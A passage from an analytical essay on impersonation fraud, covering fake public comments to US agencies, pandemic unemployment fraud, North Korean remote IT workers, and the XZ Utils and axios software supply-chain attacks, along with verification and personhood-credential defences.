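A simpler kind of impersonation succeeded on a much larger scale. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), by the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reported that Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of messaging accounts worldwide. The targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists. Many of the false messages claimed to come from Signal's support service and asked for a verification code. These standard texts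 required no cloned voice and very little writing skill. In one version, the spies connected their own device to the account while the victim kept using it, so the victim had no obvious sign of a problem.

The agencies did not publish the number of attempts, so the success rate could still be very low. But thousands of compromised accounts are a serious loss, and given that loss, the public failures of the Rubio and Wiles impersonators are poor evidence that officials are safe from impersonation.

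The lack of known false orders is better evidence. If a ministry had changed a policy because an impostor told it to, the real official would probably have seen the result and denied ordering it, and many people would have known. A government might hide such an embarrassment for a while, but would find it harder to hide for years.

An impostor could influence a decision with false information, at less risk of exposure than with a false order. For example, someone posing as a president's aide might hint that the president would accept a certain tariff, and a foreign minister might then ask for less in the next round of talks. The minister would still make the decision through the proper procedure, so there would be no false order to trace. Officials can guard against this by recording the source of each claim about the other side's position and confirming the important ones through their embassy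 before the talks begin.

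## Public comments and benefit claims filed in other people's names

An agency that invites the public to comment on a proposed rule has to accept messages from strangers and has no time to question each one, whereas a minister's staff can confirm a new contact before anyone replies. An unemployment office must likewise take claims from anyone who reports losing a job. Impersonators can therefore file comments and claims in bulk under names copied from a database, without first winning anybody's trust.

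US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take written comments and consider them before deciding. They rarely ask commenters for proof of identity, and California's open-meetings law even lets people address a local board under an alias. Confirming 20,000 comments at five minutes each would take one clerk about 42 working weeks.

### The 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, took comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received over 22 million comments, a record. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Almost all the fakes came from three sources.

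| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | Repeal the rules | Over 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old student in California | Keep the rules | Over 7.7 million |
| Unidentified | Keep the rules | Over 1.6 million |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. It hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details by offering rewards. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* mentions discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. The companies were supposed to ask each person to join the campaign. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), they instead made up the responses and attached real consumers' names. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign* describes how one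 company took about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

None of this required modern AI. The student used invented names, and a short program can combine names with a few stock paragraphs. AI would mainly have made the comments harder to recognise as a batch, by wording each one differently. Generating 8.5 million different comments would cost about $255,000 at three cents each, the cost of the personalised phishing emails in Braunschweig.

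The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. The FCC voted three to two along party lines for repeal, and its chairman, Ajit Pai, had opposed the rules since before the comment period. The fake comments were also split fairly evenly, with about 9.3 million for keeping the rules and 8.5 million for repeal. Genuine comments do not seem to have been decisive either. *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018), by Ryan Singel of Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found that 99.7% opposed repeal, though people who write their own comments are not a representative sample of the public.

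According to documents that the attorney general obtained, the industry group wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. A former FCC chairman who had become an industry executive advised colleagues to get the comments in so that Pai could talk about how many people supported him. Such fake support helps an official defend a decision he already wants to make. It would matter more if the decision-makers were undecided, or if a legislature was considering overruling them.

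Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had broken New York law, and found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, though the organisers had ignored warning signs. A client who pays by volume and does not ask how a contractor obtained consent can therefore receive millions of false comments without ordering them. The same three firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns and helped produce over a million comments to federal agencies.

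### The emails to the South Coast air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have used targets and fees to shift sales of home furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas most agenda items attract fewer than ten comments. An undecided board member had more reason than Pai to take that many emails seriously.

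The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that exposed the campaign, quotes CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, as saying the company contacted over half a million people in the region. If so, about 4% would have had to agree to send an email. That is plausible for a list of people who have supported campaigns before, so the volume alone doesn't prove fraud.

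Other details were more suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address, although a company might also send mail that way for residents who had agreed to it. The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

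Three of the five replies indicated a false letter, but five replies are too few to estimate the overall share. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share of false letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random. People whose names had been stolen might have been more likely to reply because they were angry, or less likely because they had no idea what the message was about. If the email addresses were invented too, nobody would have received the question. Some genuine senders may also have forgotten a form they filled in months before. Assuming that the five answered correctly, and without guessing about the other 167 people, the number of false letters could be anywhere from 3 to 170 out of 172. The district called the result inconclusive.

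It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times first suggested that it had. Clevinger later denied using AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Nobody has published evidence that settles the matter. Later accounts dropped much of this uncertainty. In 2026, associations of California cities and counties wrote to lawmakers, stating as fact that the consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them, when three people had.

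The effect on the vote is just as hard to establish. The result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides, and agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said it in a sponsored article, and as a consultant he benefits from looking effective. The board was also under a lot of other pressure. A US attorney had threatened to sue over penalties on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against them. Many opponents worried about the cost of new equipment.

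Even if the emails changed two votes, that would not show that impersonation changed them, because the board might have reacted the same way to 8,000 genuine emails as to 20,000 of mixed origin. To show that false support led the board to a wrong decision, an investigator would need to know how many comments were false, how much weight members gave to the total, and what they would have done if the total had been smaller. The investigator could largely establish the number of false comments from CiviClick's records of who consented. Interviews might help with the rest, though board members may not know, or may not want to admit, what influenced them.

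The anonymous website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* now lets residents search the comments for their names. It attributes most of the comments to bulk filings by CiviClick and a second political firm, Swing Strategies. Publishing the names could bring many more victims forward, but it will also attract people who agreed to a letter and now regret it, and few others will think to search.

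### Disowned letters in the Bay Area and North Carolina

Reporters found firmer evidence of false names in a much smaller campaign around San Francisco. Board members of the Bay Area air district received emails asking for studies of the economic effects of the district's rules. The Common Sense Coalition sent the emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. The Bay Area Council, a business association, had organised the coalition. A watchdog organisation obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* identified at least ten people who denied sending the emails bearing their names.

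The ten emails the newspaper confirmed are 12% of the 85, and the true share could be higher. One of the ten supposed senders, Anthony Clewis, said, "I never wrote the letter." As in Los Angeles, nobody has shown that AI wrote the text, and a forger would hardly need it for 85 emails. The small number may have helped the campaign, because a board member might well believe that 85 residents care about a rule. The South Coast staff became suspicious when they received 20,000 emails on an obscure subject.

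The Bay Area emails also went directly to board members, so the public could not see them. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) argues that the emails rested on a false premise, because the law already requires the district to study the economic effects of its rules. The Sierra Club opposes the campaign, but a board member could have quickly checked this claim with the district's staff, without finding out who had written the emails.

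Two county commissioners in North Carolina exposed a similar problem by accident when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick. The constituents answered that they had sent nothing. The replies exposed the problem because they went to the real people's own addresses, which the forger didn't control.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both California campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. None of the five offices had opened a formal investigation when Takemura's article appeared around the same time.

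### AI-written letters to state legislators

The California cases do not show whether officials would notice that a machine had written a constituent's letter. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested this in 2020 and published the results in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 US state legislators and counted the replies. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest using the human-written ones as examples. The emails took left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control, health care and education.

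Legislators replied to about 17% of the human-written emails and about 15% of the AI-written ones. The gap is small, but with so many emails it is unlikely to be chance. On three of the six issues, there was no statistically detectable gap. If the whole gap arose because offices recognised the AI emails and ignored them, they recognised only about one in nine of those they would otherwise have answered. Clumsy writing may explain part of the gap, in which case they recognised fewer.

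A reply shows only that an office treated the letter as ordinary mail, which many offices answer with a standard text. The experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote, or whether staff added the letter to a tally of opinion, which they could do without replying. It also sent each office only a few letters, so it is weak evidence of how offices would react to thousands on the same subject. GPT-3 is now very old, and a current model would presumably close most of the gap. Legislative staff may have become more suspicious since then, but ignoring more AI-written letters would also mean ignoring more real constituents who used AI to write theirs.

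### Unemployment benefits during the pandemic

False benefit claims can cause far larger losses than false comments, which do harm only if they influence somebody. A false claim only has to pass processing to be paid. In *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), the federal auditor GAO estimated that fraud in US unemployment programmes during the COVID-19 pandemic totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. The Labor Department objected that the method probably overstated the total. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times the losses the FBI recorded from business email compromise in 2025, though the pandemic programmes ran for longer than a year.

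The estimate covers all fraud, including real people who lied about their work, so impersonation accounts for an unknown but clearly large part of it. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in payments with signs of fraud, such as Social Security numbers that belonged to dead people or federal prisoners, or were used in several states. Impostors used one number to file claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid a total of more than $222,000.

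Normally a state checks an unemployment claim against the wages employers have reported and asks the last employer why the person left. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others outside the ordinary system, who often had no such records. At first, claimants only had to certify that they were eligible. Congress also paid states to drop the usual unpaid first week, which had given staff some time to review claims. It added $600 a week to every benefit, and claimants could backdate their claims, so one approval could release thousands of dollars at once.

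Those decisions were made because new claims had risen from about 200,000 a week to about six million at the peak, and people with no income could not wait months for a clerk to examine their papers. But the remaining checks relied heavily on names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which criminals could buy after years of data breaches. Anyone with the stolen details could pass the checks in one state after another, which made this a correlated failure on a national scale. The fraud did not require voice clones or fluent letters, and nearly all of it happened before ChatGPT existed.

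In December 2020, Congress restored some of the checks by requiring new claimants to document their earlier work and states to verify identities. Many states hired private companies to compare a photograph of the claimant's face with an identity document. States also made more use of a shared system that flags details appearing in claims in more than one state. The Labor Department later helped some states offer identity checks at post offices for people who could not complete the online process.

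The stricter checks also shut out honest claimants. At the end of 2020, California suspended more than a million claims as suspicious. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that over half were legitimate. Those people lost their income, in some cases for weeks, because the state could not tell them apart from impostors.

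Even a fairly good check can stop mostly honest claims when fraud is rare. In an invented example, a state receives a million claims, 13% of them false, and its check stops 90% of the false claims and 5% of the honest ones. It stops 117,000 false claims and 43,500 honest ones. If fraud then falls to 1%, the same check stops 9,000 false claims and 49,500 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it stops are honest. A check that makes sense during a wave of fraud can do more harm than good once fraud has fallen. A state can limit the harm by giving people a fast way to appeal and, when the evidence against them is weak, by paying them while it decides.

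### What a ban on AI comments can do

California responded to the comment campaigns with SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no votes against it in either house. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's main laws on records, meetings and rulemaking. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

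The first part may change little. Legislative staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) that no agency was treating AI systems as people. The ban on false representation is more substantive, but its section sets no penalty of its own and applies only if the sender used AI. It would not have covered a company in the net neutrality case that copied names from a stolen database, and CiviClick denies having used AI. Other laws may cover such cases. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists an update to the state's false impersonation laws in the same package of bills.

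SB 1159 also lets agencies use the detection tools that an earlier law requires large AI companies to provide. According to the committee staff's description of that law, the tools identify audio, images and video, so they wouldn't help with emailed comments. Even a perfect detector of AI text wouldn't show whether a comment came from the person named on it. A resident with poor English may have used AI to write a sincere comment, and a forger can put a stolen name on one written without AI.

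Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials without clear criteria would interrogate commenters to find out who was human, or would dismiss inconvenient people as AIs. The amendment that protects people's own use of AI partly addresses this objection. But it still leaves officials to decide how many comments or records requests are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation", which could cause problems for a journalist who sends the same request to 300 agencies.

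Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the bill, described a broader worry in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Writing to an agency used to take some effort, so officials could take a letter as a sign that the writer cared. In the United Kingdom, a service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing a building project and then writes the objection. Its users are real people with real opinions, so this is not impersonation, but a planning office learns less from 500 such letters about how strongly people feel than it once did from 50.

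### Sampling and confirmation

An agency can find out whether a campaign is largely false by asking a random sample of the people named as senders whether they submitted the comments. If 10% of the comments are false and 50 people answer, the chance that at least one of them disowns a comment is over 99%. With 100 answers, the agency can estimate the false share to within about ten percentage points.

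Only about 3% of the people whom the South Coast staff contacted replied. At that rate, an agency would have to send more than 3,400 inquiries to get 100 answers, and those would still come from an unusual minority. Calling a smaller sample repeatedly, or sending letters to addresses from public records, would work better than one email to thousands. The agency could also ask the firm that submitted the comments for proof of consent from each person in the sample, and set the batch aside if the firm can't provide it. This would shift most of the burden to the organisation that chose to send comments in bulk.

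A cheaper measure is to email every commenter a link and count the comment only after someone clicks it. This protects people whose email addresses a forger has copied, and it would probably have prevented many of the disowned letters in California. But a forger can create new email accounts, and some genuine commenters will never see the link. The South Coast district has considered setting up a secure portal and requiring human verification of all submissions. Planning experts quoted in Planning Magazine prefer to ask for little information, such as a postcode, because people who fear a data leak may otherwise not comment. However, a postcode deters very few forgers, since anyone with a stolen name and address also has the postcode.

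Full identity checks are easier to justify for benefits than for comments. An unemployment office has to know whom it is paying, and a false claim costs it money. A commenter who criticises a local employer, or describes living in the country without papers, may have good reasons not to give a name. The people most likely to lack an identity document or a suitable phone are also among those agencies already hear from least.

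### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

False names lose most of their value if an agency ignores the number of comments and considers only their content. An argument that a rule would cost too much is no stronger in 20,000 copies than in one. The law governing US federal agencies already works roughly this way. Agencies must respond to significant points, and a court can overturn a rule if they don't, but they need not follow the majority of commenters.

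Judging comments by their content alone has two weaknesses. First, some comments are testimony, so it matters who wrote them. A nurse might report that patients come in with breathing problems on smoggy days, but so could a fake persona with an invented nursing career. An agency should confirm who the writer is before it relies on such a fact, which is feasible because it will rely on few of them. Second, AI can produce thousands of different arguments with plausible references, and staff would have to read them all to find the good ones. They could use AI to group similar points, but a person should check what the software has discarded.

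Elected boards can also legitimately consider how many people support a proposal. A properly sampled opinion survey measures this much better than emailed comments do, because the board chooses whom to ask and forgers can't add themselves to the sample. Surveys cost money and few people have a firm view on furnace rules, so a board would probably reserve them for its most important decisions.

### Personhood credentials

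In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way for commenters to prove that they are real people without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would check each applicant once, perhaps in person, and give them one digital credential. When the holder visited a website, their phone would produce a cryptographic proof that it held a valid credential, without showing which one.

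The phone would also produce a different pseudonym for each website, to keep one person from being counted many times. An air district would see the same pseudonym whenever the same credential holder returned, so it could count that person once. If the system worked as designed, the issuer and the agencies could not link a person's pseudonyms across websites, even by sharing their records. Commenters could therefore still use an alias, as California law allows.

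The credential would not show that the holder wrote the comment, believed it or lived in the district. If an agency accepted credentials from more than one issuer, a person could collect several and comment more than once. Holders could also sell or lend theirs. At a hypothetical price of $10 per use, repeating the broadband industry's 8.5 million comments would cost $85 million instead of $4.2 million, and 20,000 comments would cost $200,000. A campaign of 85 emails would cost $850, which a business association could easily afford. Credentials would therefore deter the largest campaigns much more than small ones aimed at a few board members.

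They would not have stopped most benefit fraud by themselves either, since an unemployment office needs a name and a work history as well as proof that a person exists. The careful check at the start would help, but an impostor with stolen documents would also attack there.

The scheme's main dangers come from who controls it. An issuer that could refuse or cancel credentials could silence people, and someone who lost a credential or could not reach an office would be unable to take part. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers for this reason, although each additional issuer makes it easier for one person to get duplicate credentials. An agency could reduce the harm by continuing to read comments without credentials and using credentials only to report how many people took each side. A person without a credential could then still raise an argument that changes the rule.

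## False job applicants and false software contributors

Someone who files a comment under a false name has to pass only one check, while someone who uses a false identity to get a job or become a trusted contributor to a software project has to maintain it for months or years. In return, they get a position from which they can act repeatedly. North Korea's remote workers are the largest known example.

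### How a false applicant passes hiring

Sanctions bar American companies from employing North Koreans, so North Korean IT workers apply under other people's identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes a group that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. An ordinary background check would not expose such an applicant, because it confirms that the name and work history belong to a real person without confirming that the applicant is that person.

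The employer then sent a laptop to what it thought was the worker's home but was a "laptop farm", a house where a paid helper kept such machines running. The helpers attached devices that relay a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet, so a worker overseas could use the laptop and appear to be in New Jersey. Kejia Wang, who managed the scheme in the United States, supervised at least five helpers, who together had hundreds of computers. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

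The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a notice from October, says that workers now pay American helpers to appear on camera, attend interviews, pass identity checks, and supply fingerprints and urine samples. The workers also rent real people's professional networking accounts, which may have years of genuine activity. An employer who insists on a live video interview may therefore meet a real American, and deepfake-detection software would find nothing wrong.

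### What AI contributes

Anthropic (2025) found North Korean workers using its Claude models to invent careers for their personas, fit CVs to job advertisements, rehearse interviews and get help during coding tests. But about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61% of the activity, and interview preparation only 10%. Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook and what a smiley means.

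Anthropic concluded that these people could not write code or professional English without AI, and that North Korea no longer needs to train workers for years at elite universities. The first conclusion may be true of the accounts it studied, but those accounts probably overrepresent the weakest workers. Someone who needs Claude for every task leaves more traces in Anthropic's records than a good programmer who rarely uses it.

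The FBI's notice also describes North Koreans who get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. They would have less reason to hire them if AI could do the whole job.

Other investigators also found AI in use, with mixed results. According to Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025), AI helps workers hold several jobs at once. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes applicants who sometimes repeated AI-generated answers word for word in interviews, which an alert interviewer might notice. Mascellino's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (June 2026) reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a group that combined AI-assisted interviews with a laptop farm. AI seems to let less skilled people hold these jobs, and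 hold more of them at once, but nobody has published a count of placements before and after AI became available.

### The number of companies and what the workers did

Citing court records, Fortune (2025) reported that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had unknowingly hired thousands of these workers. The United Nations estimates that the scheme has earned $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. According to a defector, each worker has to earn $10,000 a month. At that rate, the UN estimate implies roughly 2,100 to 5,000 workers, which fits the "thousands" in the FBI's 2026 notice.

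Prosecutions have covered only a small part of these schemes. The one Wang managed earned just over $5 million in nearly four years, about half a percent of even the lower UN figure for that period. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* describes two smaller schemes that affected almost 70 companies and earned $1.2 million. The Justice Department said the two men were the seventh and eighth US laptop farmers sentenced in five months. Its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to five years for selling stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies.

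Wang's scheme brought in about $50,000 per company, and the two smaller ones about $17,000. A programmer paid $100,000 a year earns those sums in six months and two months, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months.

Most of the workers apparently did the work they were hired for. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85% to 90% of the revenue. The workers almost always take data, partly because most have to record their screens to prove to their own managers that they are working. One person in Wang's scheme spent about ten weeks in early 2024 accessing the files of a Californian defence contractor, including export-controlled technical data. Some workers turned to extortion after their employers discovered them. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes an FBI warning that they held stolen code and data hostage until companies paid.

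A company that hires a false applicant has made a wrong decision, but there are no public reports of a North Korean employee steering an employer's policy. The lack of reports is weak evidence about infiltrators with other aims, because these workers mainly wanted salaries and a programmer hired to build web pages has little say in company policy.

### How employers found them

IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) summarises five suspected cases that the security company Huntress investigated that year. Two employees of one company had submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards with different personal details. Both photographs showed the same damage on the back of the card, because the workers had used a single card. In other cases, laptop records showed that someone had plugged in a remote-control device.

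Huntress also found that activity on three of the accounts peaked at midnight Universal Time, which is nine in the morning in Pyongyang. This proves little by itself, since it is also nine in Seoul and Tokyo and eight in Beijing, and the three employees claimed to be Chinese. The timing was more persuasive together with the false papers and the services the workers used to hide their location.

Some of the five worked in healthcare and in sales and marketing, so a company that checks only its remote programmers may miss impostors in other jobs. The known cases also overrepresent careless impostors, because a worker with a well-made passport and a regular daytime schedule would be less likely to appear in a report.

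Police can find many workers at once by finding a laptop farm. In October 2024, investigators searched eight locations connected with Wang's scheme and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The workers have since adapted by spreading their laptops across more, smaller farms.

### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

Employers at least check a new hire's papers, but many free software projects accept help from anyone who sends useful code, and some of these projects' code runs on millions of computers. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing data. For years Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, maintained it almost alone.

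In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, competent improvements to the project's mailing list. The following spring, two other unknown people, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", started complaining there about slow progress. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

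Neither critic has any known history outside this affair. Investigators widely suspect that the same group ran all three personas, though nobody has proved it. If so, Kumar and Ens played a similar role to the false lawyer in the alleged $129 million fraud, by making one group's view look to Collin like the view of several independent people. Because Jia Tan was already there as the one helpful candidate, they did not have to vouch for Jia Tan by name and only had to make Collin, a tired volunteer, feel that he owed the users a successor.

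By January 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a new version that March. In February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by chance. While running performance tests, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. Test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems already included it, but the stable versions that most servers run did not. Jia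 Tan had been pressing Linux distributors to adopt the new release, and Fedora and Ubuntu both had major releases due in April.

Nobody has established that AI played any part in this. Jia Tan began more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and won Collin's trust with ordinary emails and working code. Nobody has publicly shown who was behind the name.

Jia Tan gained more authority than any other impostor described here and held it for over a year. This was not lasting control, because the exposure of one deception ended it. Collin removed Jia Tan's access, and distributors went back to earlier versions. Other projects also became more alert. In April 2024, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software, reported that several people with little record of contributing had emailed to ask for control of a popular project. The foundation gave none of them access.

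### The false founder and axios

The attackers who compromised the axios package in 2026 took over an existing maintainer's computer instead of trying to become maintainers themselves. Axios is free code that helps JavaScript programs send and receive data over the internet. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google's Threat Intelligence Group report that its two release lines are usually downloaded over 100 million and 83 million times a week. They attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea that mainly seeks money.

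About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes Saayman's account of what followed. The attackers invited him to a workspace on the messaging service Slack, which had the company's branding, links to its LinkedIn posts, and what he presumes were fake profiles of its staff and of other software maintainers. Then they arranged a Microsoft Teams video meeting that several people seemed to attend. A message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote access to his computer and to his account at npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages.

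Saayman says the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness. That could mean a deepfake or just copied photographs, and nobody has established that they used AI.

Assured (2026) reports that the attackers also scheduled such calls without urgency, which is rare in social engineering. So a rule to be suspicious of hurried requests would not have helped Saayman.

The attackers published the first malicious version of axios at 00:21 Universal Time on 31 March 2026. According to VentureBeat, the first infection came 89 seconds later, and Huntress confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its own customers. Many companies' computers install new versions automatically, so the attackers did not need to deceive employees there. At its usual rate, axios would have had about 2.8 million downloads while the malicious versions were available, but many programs request a particular older version,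 so the number of infections must be far lower.

Outsiders detected the attack at around 01:00. Sharma (2026), in *Behind the Scenes*, writes that his company, StepSecurity, noticed it before any public disclosure, using automated tools that included an AI that examines new packages. He is describing his own company's product, but detection within about 40 minutes suggests automated monitoring. Users posted warnings on the project's page, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them.

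Another axios contributor with independent access, DigitalBrainJS, stopped the attack. At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS told users about the deleted warnings, proposed marking the bad versions as unsafe and contacted npm directly. The registry removed the versions at 03:15, when they had been available for just under three hours. SecurityWeek says that the attackers had infected Saayman's computer about two weeks earlier, which would mean that nobody noticed their access until they used it, but his own timeline gives that date only for the first approach.

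Other maintainers received similar approaches. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Pelle Wessman refused twice and the attackers vanished. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* describes a later warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, that unknown attackers were still using the method.

### Patience and authority

| | North Korean workers | XZ Utils | axios |
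|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the main harm | Salary starts once hired; jobs often last months | 28 months | About two weeks |
| False identities | At least 80 in one scheme | Jia Tan and probably two or more supporters | A founder and several apparent colleagues |
| Authority gained | An ordinary employee's access | The right to change and publish the software | Use of the lead maintainer's account |
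| Discovery | Faulty papers, device records, police searches | One engineer investigating slow logins, after 34 days | Automated tools and users, after about 40 minutes |

The axios attackers got in about 60 times faster than Jia Tan, and defenders found their malicious code about 1,200 times faster. The speed of discovery depended more on how the attackers used their access than on how they got it. The axios attackers infected every computer that installed the new version, which security software can detect. Jia Tan's backdoor would do nothing harmful until somebody with the key connected, and it was discovered because it slightly slowed remote logins, which most people would have ignored. Jia Tan had also taken the time to become a trusted maintainer, so the malicious updates involved no stolen password or strange login to investigate.

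Two of the three cases are linked to North Korea, and John Hammond of Huntress told Assured that the country's worker schemes use methods similar to those used in the axios attack. The three cases should therefore not be treated as independent samples of what impostors around the world can do.

### The cost of a long-running persona

Whoever ran the Jia Tan persona had to write good code, answer emails politely and remember what the persona had told people. If the work took half the time of a programmer who cost $150,000 a year, 28 months of it would cost $175,000. If only one such persona in 20 gained control of a useful project, each success would cost $3.5 million. These figures are guesses, but they show why few groups would have tried it. A government could pay, though it would have to take skilled people away from other work.

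AI can now write much of a false persona's code and correspondence, and keep track of what each persona has said. If that reduced the cost of a persona to $10,000, and one in 20 succeeded, each success would cost $200,000, which a criminal group could afford. The savings would be greatest for personas that only need to chat.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas while telling users that everyone was human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Sending that many messages by hand would have taken about 490 full-time workers, each typing one message a minute.

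These relationships were shallow and don't show that AI could pass as a colleague on a technical project for two years. Instructions moved each persona through a fixed sequence of stages, and the software tracked which users had become suspicious. AI did most of the writing, but the company still had to hire real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, mainly for live video calls and social media follows. The North Korean workers also use AI for most of their writing but still have to pay people to attend interviews and receive laptops.

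North Korea avoids almost all of the cost of gaining an employer's trust, because the employer pays the false employee a salary in the meantime.

AI doesn't shorten the time it takes to win that trust. If a maintainer waits a year before giving a contributor more access, an AI persona has to wait a year too. The attacker can run a hundred personas during that year, but if they share internet addresses, payment accounts or habits of phrasing, investigators who find one may be able to find many of the others. Huntress's two employees with one identity card are a simple example.

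### Checks on a trusted insider

TechRadar's *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies* lists meeting new employees in person among the bureau's earlier recommendations. One meeting is not enough if a paid stand-in attends it, but the company could have the employee collect the laptop in person and then join regular video calls with somebody who was at the handover. A stand-in would then have to keep attending for as long as the job lasted, which would cost more and leave a witness who could go to the police. Volunteer projects can rarely pay for travel, and a meeting would confirm that Jia Tan existed without showing whether the contributor was honest.

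Monitoring behaviour works at a distance but can harm honest employees. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 remote workers are impostors, and one warning sign, such as a hidden location, flags 80% of impostors and 2% of everyone else. It flags 8 impostors and about 200 honest people. If the company investigates only those who also show a second, independent sign with the same error rates, it investigates about 6 impostors and 4 honest people. The FBI recommends combining signals in this way and warns of an unusually high risk of false alarms. Real signals aren't fully independent, since an honest employee who is travelling may both hide their location and work odd hours. The company should therefore ask employees for an explanation before it dismisses them.

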